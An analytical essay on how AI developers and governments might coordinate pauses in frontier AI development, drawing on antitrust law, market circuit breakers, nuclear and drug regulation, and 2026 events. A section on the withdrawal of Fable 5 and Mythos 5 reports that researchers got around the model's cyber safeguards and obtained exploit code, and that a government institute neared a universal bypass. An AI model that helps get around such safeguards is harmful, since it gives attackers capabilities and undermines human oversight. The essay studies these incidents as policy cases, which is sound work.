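Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a shared pause is such an agreement. Good intentions may not be a defense. In 1978, the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended as a way to protect the public from unsafe buildings. The court held that the society could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous, which is similar to the argument for pausing.

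Antitrust enforcers have good reason to be suspicious of a shared pause. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without a trial. The carmakers had also agreed to develop a technology more slowly, but their delay harmed the public.

Alaga and Schuett tentatively suggest that each developer could sign a separate contract with a third party, such as the Frontier Model Forum, instead of with its rivals, though they say they are not antitrust experts. This may still break antitrust law, since US courts sometimes treat separate contracts with one middleman as a single conspiracy, as they did when Apple signed up five publishers to raise e-book prices. It would be safer for lawmakers to grant an antitrust exemption, as they have in other industries on matters of public importance.

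The legal risk is probably greatest for broad pauses on release. A common testing standard, or a promise to tell other developers about a dangerous result, restricts competition much less. But legal uncertainty alone may stop a company's lawyers from approving anything stronger. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July open letter on slowing down, named antitrust as one of the difficulties.

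### How stock markets stop together

Stock exchanges already use a shared pause. If the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes across the whole US market. It stops again at 13 percent, and at 20 percent it ends for the day. The 7 and 13 percent halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. Nobody can sell during a halt, so no trader has to worry about being the only one who stopped.

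These circuit breakers stopped the market four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, as investors reacted to COVID-19. Each halt came after the index had fallen 7 percent. The halts didn't stop prices from falling, and on the first three days the index closed down more than 7 percent, including 12 percent on March 16. They were meant more to give people time to think and find buyers. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm, although the exchanges were partly judging their own system.

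Regulators have moved the circuit breaker's trigger in both directions, first to correct for a false alarm and then for what looked like a missed one. In October 1997, when the trigger was a fixed number of points on the Dow Jones index, trading stopped after a fall of only about 4.5 percent. Many people thought the halt was needless, and the next year regulators raised the first level to 10 percent. In May 2010 the Dow briefly fell about 9 percent within the day without triggering a halt, and regulators later lowered the first level to 7 percent.

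China's attempt went badly. Under rules that took effect on January 4, 2016, a 5 percent fall in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall ended it for the day. The market hit both levels on the first day. On January 7 it hit the first level within about a quarter of an hour of opening, and when trading resumed it reached the second in a couple of minutes. Regulators suspended the system that evening, after four trading days.

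The rule may have made the selling worse. An investor who expects the market to close soon has a reason to sell immediately, which brings the closure nearer. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and colleagues, 2024) derives it from a model of rational investors and finds that a circuit breaker makes prices more volatile, so its own trigger is easier to reach. China's two levels were only 2 percentage points apart, so after the first halt prices could fall very little before reaching the second. Investors also had other reasons to sell that week, because the currency was falling and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire.

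AI developers could face a magnet effect too. If they expected a shared pause on training once any model reached a certain capability, each would want to finish its largest run and release its newest model before the pause began. A company might also stockpile chips and data to use when the pause ended. A pause that took effect without warning would reduce the rush, but developers are unlikely to sign an agreement that allows one.

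A market-wide trading halt is also much easier to run than a shared AI pause. Everyone can see the index, the exchange controls the trading system, and a false halt lasts 15 minutes. In AI, the developer takes the measurements, nobody can pause all the leading companies, and a pause may last for months.

### The calls to slow down together

Anthropic dropped its own general pause commitment in February 2026 and asked for a collective alternative on June 4. In *When AI builds itself*, the company says it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is a prediction and not quite a promise, but it fits the arithmetic above, where a company is much more willing to stop when its rivals stop too.

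Anthropic says a shared pause would require several well-funded labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who judges disputes. Anthropic compares this with the treaty that removed intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but points out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. It also argues that a company pausing alone would accomplish much less, because this would mostly change which company was in front.

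Critics doubted Anthropic's motive. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down". Anthropic's conditions are so hard to meet that it could endorse a pause with little risk of ever having to pause. But the conditions are roughly what the problem requires, and a company that wanted only good publicity could have asked for something vaguer.

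OpenAI took a similar position four days later. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) proposed an international organization that would coordinate the leading AI projects and, among other goals, let the world slow frontier development when necessary. They also called for building an automated AI researcher, which would speed up development, though OpenAI thinks it needs one to make enough progress on safety.

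In late July, employees of the leading companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, prints the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories write that AI companies may be close to automating AI research and that society "may need the option to buy time". Because competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

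The letter had 1,224 signatures by the next day. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed it. A count made around the launch suggests that support varied between companies:

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

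The shares are rough because the staff numbers come from LinkedIn. xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously absent. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) counted 267 anonymous names out of 1,134 in a copy of the list from launch day. So nearly a quarter of the early signatories withheld their names, even though some of their bosses had signed.

The wording leaves out everything that would be hard to agree on, including a trigger, a length, a method of checking and a body to make the decision. Fortune called the language careful and slightly vague. Mowshowitz thinks the vagueness was the right choice because it let people sign even if they disagree about how soon a slowdown will be needed. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found the wording too soft and objected that phrases like "address emerging risks" blur the difference between today's security problems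 and human extinction. Both may be right, since a letter that defined the trigger would have been more useful but would probably have drawn far fewer signatures.

In early September, a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on the leading labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, with independent verification. A few days later, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI would work with other labs on voluntary standards "with or without government support". OpenAI also wanted shared rules on when development should slow or stop. According to The Next Web, Pachocki had just argued that no lab should keep scaling up at maximum speed.

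Anthropic sounded less enthusiastic about pacing when it addressed investors in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's stock market filing as saying that pacing has to happen across the industry and that Anthropic won't do it alone. On his reading, Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. A company preparing to sell shares has reason to play down any willingness to sacrifice revenue, but the filing's main point matches that of the June statement.

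### Washington and Beijing

The developers want governments to organize the slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman said in July he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace development. But President Trump has refused to put on the "brakes".

The two main objections to a shared pause are money and China. Axios puts the share of the stock market tied to AI at roughly 40 percent. When one developer pauses, investors can move their money to its rivals, but a shared pause would reduce every developer's expected profits at once. Some of that reduction would be a real loss and some only a fall in what shareholders had hoped to earn from everyone else, though politicians would probably notice both.

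American officials also fear that a US slowdown would let China take the lead. That is a reason to include Chinese companies in a pause rather than limit it to American ones. Dean Ball, who leads work on strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks an agreement between the two countries would be enough to start.

The two governments have at least started to talk. Axios reported in September that they had agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with incidents. Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), but he gave no details. Neither government has publicly committed to pausing anything. An incident channel could still be useful, because the third step of coordinated pausing requires developers to hear about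 a dangerous result in another developer's model.

A full agreement would require much more of both countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from 2025, would halt work toward superintelligence until it could be done safely. The paper acknowledges that the treaty would give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets through inspections, but argues that the danger of racing outweighs these drawbacks. The Council on Foreign Relations describes even Anthropic's looser proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control.

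### Who gains while everyone waits?

The example assumes that a shared pause leaves every developer's relative position unchanged, but whether it does depends on what the pause covers. If it stops only models above a certain capability, the leader has to stop first while the others catch up. Suppose this moves $3 billion in future business from the leader to a laggard. A false pause then costs the leader $5 billion, which raises its threshold to 9.1 percent. The laggard makes a net gain of $1 billion from the same pause, so it would want one even if there were no danger.

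A pause that freezes everyone's research favors the leader, which can keep selling the best model without being overtaken. A developer might therefore start calling for caution soon after it takes the lead. The evidence for this in 2026 is mixed. Anthropic supplied the most signatures for the July letter when one critic was calling it the top lab. But hundreds of people at OpenAI and Google also signed, and OpenAI endorsed the letter while it was trying to catch up.

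That critic, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, proposed a different solution (quoted in Willison, 2026). The lab with the top model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. Howard doesn't favor slowing down, but said a company that really wanted to should do this. The agreement would answer the suspicion that the leader is protecting its position. But a rival could use the top model to overtake the leader, and would then face the same restriction while others overtook it, so the frontier might keep moving. The agreement would also keep the labs close together, and in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, labs skimp most on safety when they are close.

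A developer might also raise a false alarm on purpose. In the example, a developer that triggers a shared pause loses $2 billion, while its four rivals lose $8 billion in total. If its own model is behind schedule, it may lose almost nothing. Alaga and Schuett raise a related concern that, when developers use different auditors, a developer that is behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up.

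A scheme could discourage frivolous alarms by letting a developer trigger a pause only with a failed test of its own model. The developer would then have to admit that it had built something dangerous, and it might be the last to resume. This would stop most frivolous alarms but also discourage honest ones, and the developer would again have to weigh a large loss of its own against harm that falls mostly on other people. An auditor that chose when to test and reported the results itself would avoid some of this conflict.

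### The developer that stays out

A pause that covers four of the five developers may protect them much less than one that covers all five, because customers who want a better model need only one company to sell it. If the fifth developer had enough chips to serve everyone, each of the other four could lose the full $8 billion, and their thresholds would return to 16.7 percent. But chips are scarce, so the fifth developer could probably take only part of the business. If it took a quarter of each rival's $8 billion, the thresholds would be about 7.4 percent and it would gain $8 billion.

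The reward for staying out of the pause therefore grows as more developers join, and so does the reward for cheating. Anthropic writes that a developer that quietly continues while others pause "could inherit the lead". It would need only a small advantage, because the others would have stopped improving.

How much developers outside the pause matter depends on how far behind they are. If the leading country is four to eight months ahead, as in the estimates Gan cites, a shared pause of two or three weeks among the leading American companies would use up only a small part of the lead, so it might be feasible without China. A pause of six months might use up all of it. Developers would then worry about their country losing its position, as they had worried about losing their own, and each would have a patriotic reason to keep its threshold high.

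## Would an outside authority set the threshold better?

A regulator doesn't lose customers when an AI developer pauses, so it has no commercial reason to set the threshold high. It can still set the threshold too high or too low. The US nuclear regulator once let a reactor keep running partly to save its owner money. Economists have long accused drug regulators of the opposite error, holding back good medicines for fear of approving bad ones. In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models for almost three weeks. That was probably a false alarm, but outsiders can't be sure, because the government published neither its evidence nor the threshold it applied.

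### Who controls a reactor's settings

The owner of a US reactor can't loosen its safety settings on its own. Under eCFR's *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*, a license applicant proposes technical specifications, including the setpoints for automatic shutdown, and gives its reasons for them. Once the NRC approves the specifications, they are attached to the operating license, and changing them takes a license amendment that the NRC must also approve. The owners of Babcock & Wilcox reactors therefore had to persuade the agency before they could raise their trip settings in 1986.

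A nuclear plant's owner does most of the safety analysis, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission mainly has a veto. This arrangement might suit AI, because developers know far more about their models than any agency does. A developer could propose a pause threshold and the tests behind it, and the agency could accept or reject them. The developer then couldn't raise the threshold a week before a launch without the agency's approval.

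The rule on restarting may be worth copying too. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the owner must shut it down and can't restart it until the NRC agrees. A spurious trip like the one at Indian Point doesn't exceed a safety limit, so the owner can restart the reactor without permission. An AI developer could likewise be free to end a precautionary pause without permission, unless tests showed its model had crossed a fixed limit. It would then have less to fear from pausing early.

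### Who watches a clinical trial

Drug companies often give up some control over when to stop a clinical trial. A data monitoring committee of outside experts reviews the results as they arrive and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial (Hall Render, *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*, 2024). The committee is generally the only group that can see how patients on each treatment are doing during the trial (King & Spalding, 2024). The company doesn't see those results, so it can't adjust the trial to suit them.

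Researchers also agree on the stopping rules beforehand. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* recommends that trial protocols state the rules, who will see the interim results and who will make the final decision to stop. Ellenberg (2012) writes in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity* that all parties should accept the rules and depart from them only if unexpected findings complicate the balance of benefit and risk.

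A rule fixed in advance can also prevent a common kind of false alarm. Suppose a committee checks a clinical trial's data five times and stops the trial whenever the difference between treatments is significant at the usual 5 percent level. Even if the treatments are equally good, the committee has about a 14 percent chance of stopping the trial. A developer that keeps retesting the same model also raises its chance of a false alarm.

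Many committees therefore ask for stronger evidence. One trial tested whether patients should restart blood-thinning drugs after a stroke caused by bleeding in the brain. Its protocol, *The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART) after stroke*, suggests that the committee may need a difference of at least three standard errors to justify stopping early. If the treatments were equal, a difference that large would appear in about 1 in 370 looks at the data.

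AI regulators could usefully copy the practice of settling the rule before anyone knows the result, but they shouldn't copy that number. In the earlier example, a cutoff three standard deviations above the average score for safe models would miss 84 percent of the dangerous ones, more than the developer's own cutoff would miss.

The committees that monitor clinical trials have limited power. US regulations require one only for a type of emergency research that enrolls patients without their consent. The company running the trial normally sets up the committee, which can only recommend stopping the trial. In AI, it would also be difficult to keep the developer blind to the results, because its staff use its models every day. But an outside group could keep its test questions secret, which would at least stop the developer from training a model to pass.

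### The reactor that ran six weeks longer

In 2001, operators of several US reactors found cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the reactor's lid. A crack running all the way around a tube could eject it and let coolant escape. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the 12 plants most at risk to shut down and inspect their tubes by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait.

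By late November, Davis-Besse in Ohio was the only plant without an agreed date. Its owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refueling shutdown on March 30. Inspections had already found cracks in all six of the other reactors of its type. NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down, and the agency's lawyers had no legal objection. FirstEnergy then offered to stop on February 16, run the reactor slightly cooler until then and take other precautions. The NRC accepted and never issued the order.

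When workers inspected the lid, they found cracks in five of its 69 tubes. They also unexpectedly found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about six inches deep through the steel of the lid, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the coolant. The lining was bulging slightly and showed signs of cracking, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO.

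The NRC's inspector general (2002), in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, concluded that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. Staff openly considered the company's costs because one of the agency's goals was to avoid unnecessary burdens on industry. The inspector general also found that the NRC seemed to have informally required "absolute proof" before shutting down a plant, although its regulations let it act whenever it lacked reasonable assurance of safety.

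Part of the problem was that the NRC feared a legal fight. One senior official told the inspector general that the agency was reluctant to act when an issue was unclear and wanted to be sure of winning. But FirstEnergy's president said he had told the NRC that he would shut the plant down voluntarily if its staff remained unconvinced, so a phone call would have been enough.

The deadline was another weakness. Staff had chosen December 31 because it gave plants time to book scarce inspection equipment, and they couldn't explain to the commissioners' advisers why January 5 would be more dangerous. They ended up defending the date instead of the need for an inspection. Any AI threshold will also be partly arbitrary, so a regulator should probably admit this when it adopts one, before a developer asks for an exception.

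In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, NRC chairman Meserve (2003) rejected most of the findings. He argued that safety came first and that the expert staff had unanimously agreed that the cracks would pose no significant safety concern before February 16. The cracks were within the range the staff had predicted. Meserve called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge the decision by corrosion that the staff hadn't known about.

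He had a point about hindsight. The corrosion had probably built up over several years, so a shutdown in December would have ended the danger six weeks sooner but wouldn't have saved the lid. But the staff's agreement was weaker than it sounds. In a first vote, three people wanted to go ahead with the shutdown order, and everyone agreed only after a manager changed the question to whether an accident was likely by February 16. GAO later found that the NRC had underestimated the risk, and that even this low estimate exceeded the level the agency generally accepted. The NRC (2004) complained that a draft of GAO's report was unbalanced.

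At the rate used earlier for a typical reactor, the six weeks were worth about $40 million in sales. The plant then stayed shut until March 2004, and FirstEnergy paid more than $5 million in NRC fines and another $28 million under a settlement. The case shows that cost can influence a regulator that doesn't pay it. It also shows that control over a setpoint isn't enough, because no relay detected corrosion and people had to decide whether to stop the plant and how much proof to require.

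### An agency that fears only disasters

An agency can also be too quick to order a pause. If a model causes a disaster, people will ask why the agency allowed it, but few will blame the agency for delaying a useful model. If the agency therefore counts only a tenth of the $2 billion that a false pause costs the public, its threshold falls to 0.02 percent, a tenth of the social threshold.

Alexander Schmidt, who ran the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), described this pressure in 1974. He said Congress had held countless hearings to criticize the approval of new drugs, but he couldn't find a single one about a failure to approve a drug. A year earlier, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman had studied a 1962 law that made companies prove their drugs worked. He found that the law cut the number of new drugs by more than half, and estimated that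 patients lost more from having fewer new drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones.

Later evidence is more mixed. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated how much risk of approving an ineffective drug the FDA should accept if it weighed that error and the rejection of an effective drug by their effects on patients. The usual limit is 2.5 percent. The best limit was 24 to 28 percent for pancreatic cancer, which is deadly and has few treatments, but only 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. An agency that applies one standard to every disease can therefore be too strict for some and too lenient for others.

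The table shows how different decision-makers would do in the earlier example, using the weaker test. In the second column, the developer bears only $50 billion of the harm from a missed pause, as before. In the third, it bears all $20 billion.

| Who sets the threshold | Society's cost per model if a missed pause costs $1,000 billion | Society's cost per model if it costs $20 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
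| Someone who weighs all costs correctly | $1.2 billion | $0.14 billion |
| The developer | $6.9 billion | $0.17 billion |
| An agency that counts a tenth of the cost of delay | $1.7 billion | $0.35 billion |
| An agency that counts the developer's lost business as a public cost | $1.9 billion | $0.17 billion |

If a disaster would be enormous, both flawed agencies do much better than the developer. The agency that fears only disasters pauses 83 percent of safe models, which is expensive, but it misses almost no dangerous ones. If a missed pause costs only $20 billion, that agency does worse than the developer. It also does worse than releasing every model untested, which would cost $0.2 billion per model.

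This supports giving an outside authority control over the most serious dangers and leaving developers more freedom over smaller ones. It also suggests that the authority doesn't have to be very good to be worth having, if it deals only with potential catastrophes. These figures leave out the cost of running the authority and the chance that it understands the tests less well than the developer.

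An AI agency might not lean toward caution as drug regulators are said to. Patients who die waiting for a drug often never know it existed, so they don't complain about the delay. If an AI model is delayed, its wealthy developer, investors and millions of customers can complain, while the people it might harm are harder to identify. An AI agency could easily end up more like the NRC, which let the Davis-Besse nuclear plant keep running past the date NRC staff had proposed for a safety inspection.

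### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organizations that defend computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the findings, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive to fix or withdraw Fable, and that Anthropic's chief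 executive had declined.

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, and took effect at once. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of the bypass.

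Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, but it also sold competing models. Analysts quoted in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) disagreed about Amazon's motives. Its researchers may simply have been alarmed, and some reports suggest that Amazon went to Anthropic first. Still, a company that can trigger a halt to a rival's product has a reason to exaggerate a danger. Before acting on such a report, an authority should repeat the test itself or have a neutral laboratory do so.

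The government eased the order in stages, first letting Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of trusted US organizations on June 26. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that work with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" on the risks (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable was available again the next day.

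A new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, seems to have ended the dispute. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in more than 99 percent of cases, the classifier blocks the technique Amazon found. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic had already set Fable's classifiers to refuse many requests that were probably safe, and it accepted many more of these small interruptions to end one large one.

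### What the withdrawal cost

No figure for Anthropic's lost revenue is public. The company could still sell its older models, but it lost its newest one three days after launch and had to explain this to business customers who had expected a reliable service. It had also recently filed confidentially to sell shares, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. According to Roytburg, investors had to consider that the government could switch off Anthropic's main product overnight.

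Users had no warning either. Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, said dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access during important research. French politicians called the episode a reason to buy from European developers. Security teams lost a tool for finding flaws in their own software, and Chris Wysopal, a cofounder of the security company Veracode, said the order hurt defenders as well as attackers.

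Rivals probably gained less than they would have from a voluntary pause by Anthropic, because the government also pressured OpenAI. At the administration's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-approved partners. The drawback was that OpenAI's other customers also had to wait.

### Was it a false alarm?

Amazon's researchers had got around a safeguard, so the alarm had a real cause. But nobody can say whether Fable had crossed the government's threshold, because the government never published one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the order, its reasons and its legal basis were secret. The most likely basis was a 2018 export control law under which the Commerce Department can privately tell a company it needs a license. The department had often used this power for chip sales to China, but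 never so broadly.

It is easier to assess whether continuing would have been safe. Anthropic tested weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried could reproduce the one attack demonstration. If these results are right, an attacker who knew about the bypass lost almost no capability when Fable was withdrawn. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability normal for any model that writes secure code. Anthropic also reports that government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

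Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake. Britain's AI Security Institute had a more worrying result. On launch day, the head of its testing team said it had made "substantial progress" toward a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behavior. The institute's partial bypass sometimes let the model carry out several steps of a malicious task. Anthropic says nobody had found a universal bypass by June 30. SiliconANGLE couldn't establish whether the British result influenced the order.

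The withdrawal was therefore probably a false pause with respect to Amazon's technique, but it is less clear that Fable as a whole was safe to leave on sale. A government that feared a much broader bypass might have had good reason to stop the model while it checked, even if that fear was probably wrong. In the example, about 98 percent of pauses at the social threshold are false.

The stronger criticism is that the government's apparent standard was unusable. Anthropic argued that if any narrow bypass justified a recall, no developer could release a new model, since no model can resist every bypass. The company still wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process "grounded in technical facts".

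Anthropic has since started drafting a scale for rating bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It would measure how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure. Anthropic has asked governments and researchers for comments. A shared scale could at least give both sides specific criteria to argue about, but governments would still have to decide what score justifies a recall, and the companies drafting the scale would all prefer that score to be high.

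### What governments can do now

The main powers and proposals differ in who makes each decision, but under all of them the public bears most of the harm if an authority fails to halt a dangerous model.

| Arrangement | Who sets the threshold | Who sees the evidence | Who pays for a needless halt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Export order of June 2026 | The US government, without publishing it | The government, with little shown to Anthropic at first | The developer and its users |
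| Voluntary US review | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Federal agencies, and developers where appropriate | The developer, if the review delays a release |
| EU AI Act | Mostly developers, with the European Commission able to intervene | The Commission and experts it appoints | The developer and European users |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer, unless a law or contract changes this | The evaluators and the developer | The developer and its users |
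| Independent trigger | Whoever writes the rule, in advance | An independent testing body | Any developer it stops, and its users |

The voluntary review comes from an executive order that President Trump signed ten days before the Fable withdrawal. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to create classified tests of hacking ability. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The order states that this part doesn't authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

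Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the arrangement voluntary in form but points to the substantial machinery behind it. Developers had more reason to take part after June 12, since the government had shown that it could use export law against a model it didn't trust. Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just below it. But developers then can't plan around the threshold, and the public can't check whether the NSA applies the same one to every company.

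A review the developer knows about in advance should cost much less than a sudden withdrawal. If the $10 billion loss in the example built up evenly over 90 days, holding a finished model for 30 days would cost $3.3 billion. A developer that scheduled the review during launch preparations might lose almost nothing. The government already had some practice with such reviews, because its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had agreements to test major developers' models before release (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

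But deadlines can weaken a review. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the finding. An AI agency with a 30-day deadline and an inconclusive test would face the same temptation to approve the model.

The European Union has stronger formal powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand access to a model, evaluate it or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, much less than the $10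 billion cost of the false pause in the example, so the power to remove a model from the market probably matters more than the fine.

The Act leaves much of the threshold to developers. Those that follow the EU's code of practice define their own risk levels and explain why a given level is acceptable, a bit like a reactor owner proposing its own specifications. But unlike the NRC, which must approve setpoints, the Commission doesn't have to approve each threshold before a release. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission's power to stop a training run or a purely internal use is doubtful. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, both times because of dangers that arose before release.

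### Inspectors inside the company

Embedded evaluators could cover some of that gap. These are outside testers who work inside a developer with continuing access to its models, records and staff. METR and Redwood's pilot review of OpenAI showed that outsiders can find serious flaws in a company's internal monitoring. Anthropic has promised to have its technical staff work alongside government testers before major releases, although that is closer to temporary access than to permanent inspection.

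Nuclear plants have had permanent inspectors for decades, but inspection failed at Davis-Besse. The NRC's resident inspectors there knew that boric acid was on the reactor lid and was clogging air monitors. According to GAO, they didn't fully report these signs because they didn't realize how important they were. The NRC also rated the plant's operator, FirstEnergy, a good performer, so it inspected and questioned the company less. Evaluators inside an AI company would need enough expertise to recognize a danger, and someone outside the company would need the power to act on their reports.

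The evaluators would also need protection from adopting the company's view of the costs, because people who spend every day with a team may come to share its frustration with false alarms. An agency could rotate them between developers and pay them itself, as the NRC does with its inspectors. Evaluators who could order a pause would have the same reason as any agency to stop too often, unless someone also judged them on the pauses that turned out to be unnecessary.

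### A halt at a fixed level of autonomy

A more ambitious proposal would fix the trigger in advance and let an independent body decide when a model reaches it. The trigger would be based on METR's time horizon, which is how long a human would take to do the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Development would stop when the time horizon passed two months, roughly how long a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading machine learning conference.

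The proposal responds to weaknesses in OpenAI's own Critical threshold for AI that improves itself. One version requires AI to progress five times as fast as normal for several months, by which time years' worth of normal progress might already have happened. OpenAI also hasn't defined precisely how to measure this. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it listed outside evaluators for biological and hacking risks but none for self-improvement.

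A fixed trigger would take the decision away from people who profit from continuing, and developers could predict when they would reach it. But it would be hard to measure accurately whether a model had reached it. To test for a two-month horizon, evaluators need tasks that take skilled people about two months, which are expensive to create and check. If the horizon doubles every three and a half months, as the proposal assumes, an estimate off by a factor of two would mean stopping development three and a half months too early or too late.

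Autonomy is also only a stand-in for danger. A model could work alone for two months on harmless software and be poor at AI research, or become dangerously good at hacking well before it reached the threshold. Two months is somewhat arbitrary, so developers close to the threshold would ask why three months would be worse, just as the NRC commissioners' advisers asked about January 5. An independent body could answer that more easily if the law had already set the number and the body only had to judge whether a model had reached it.
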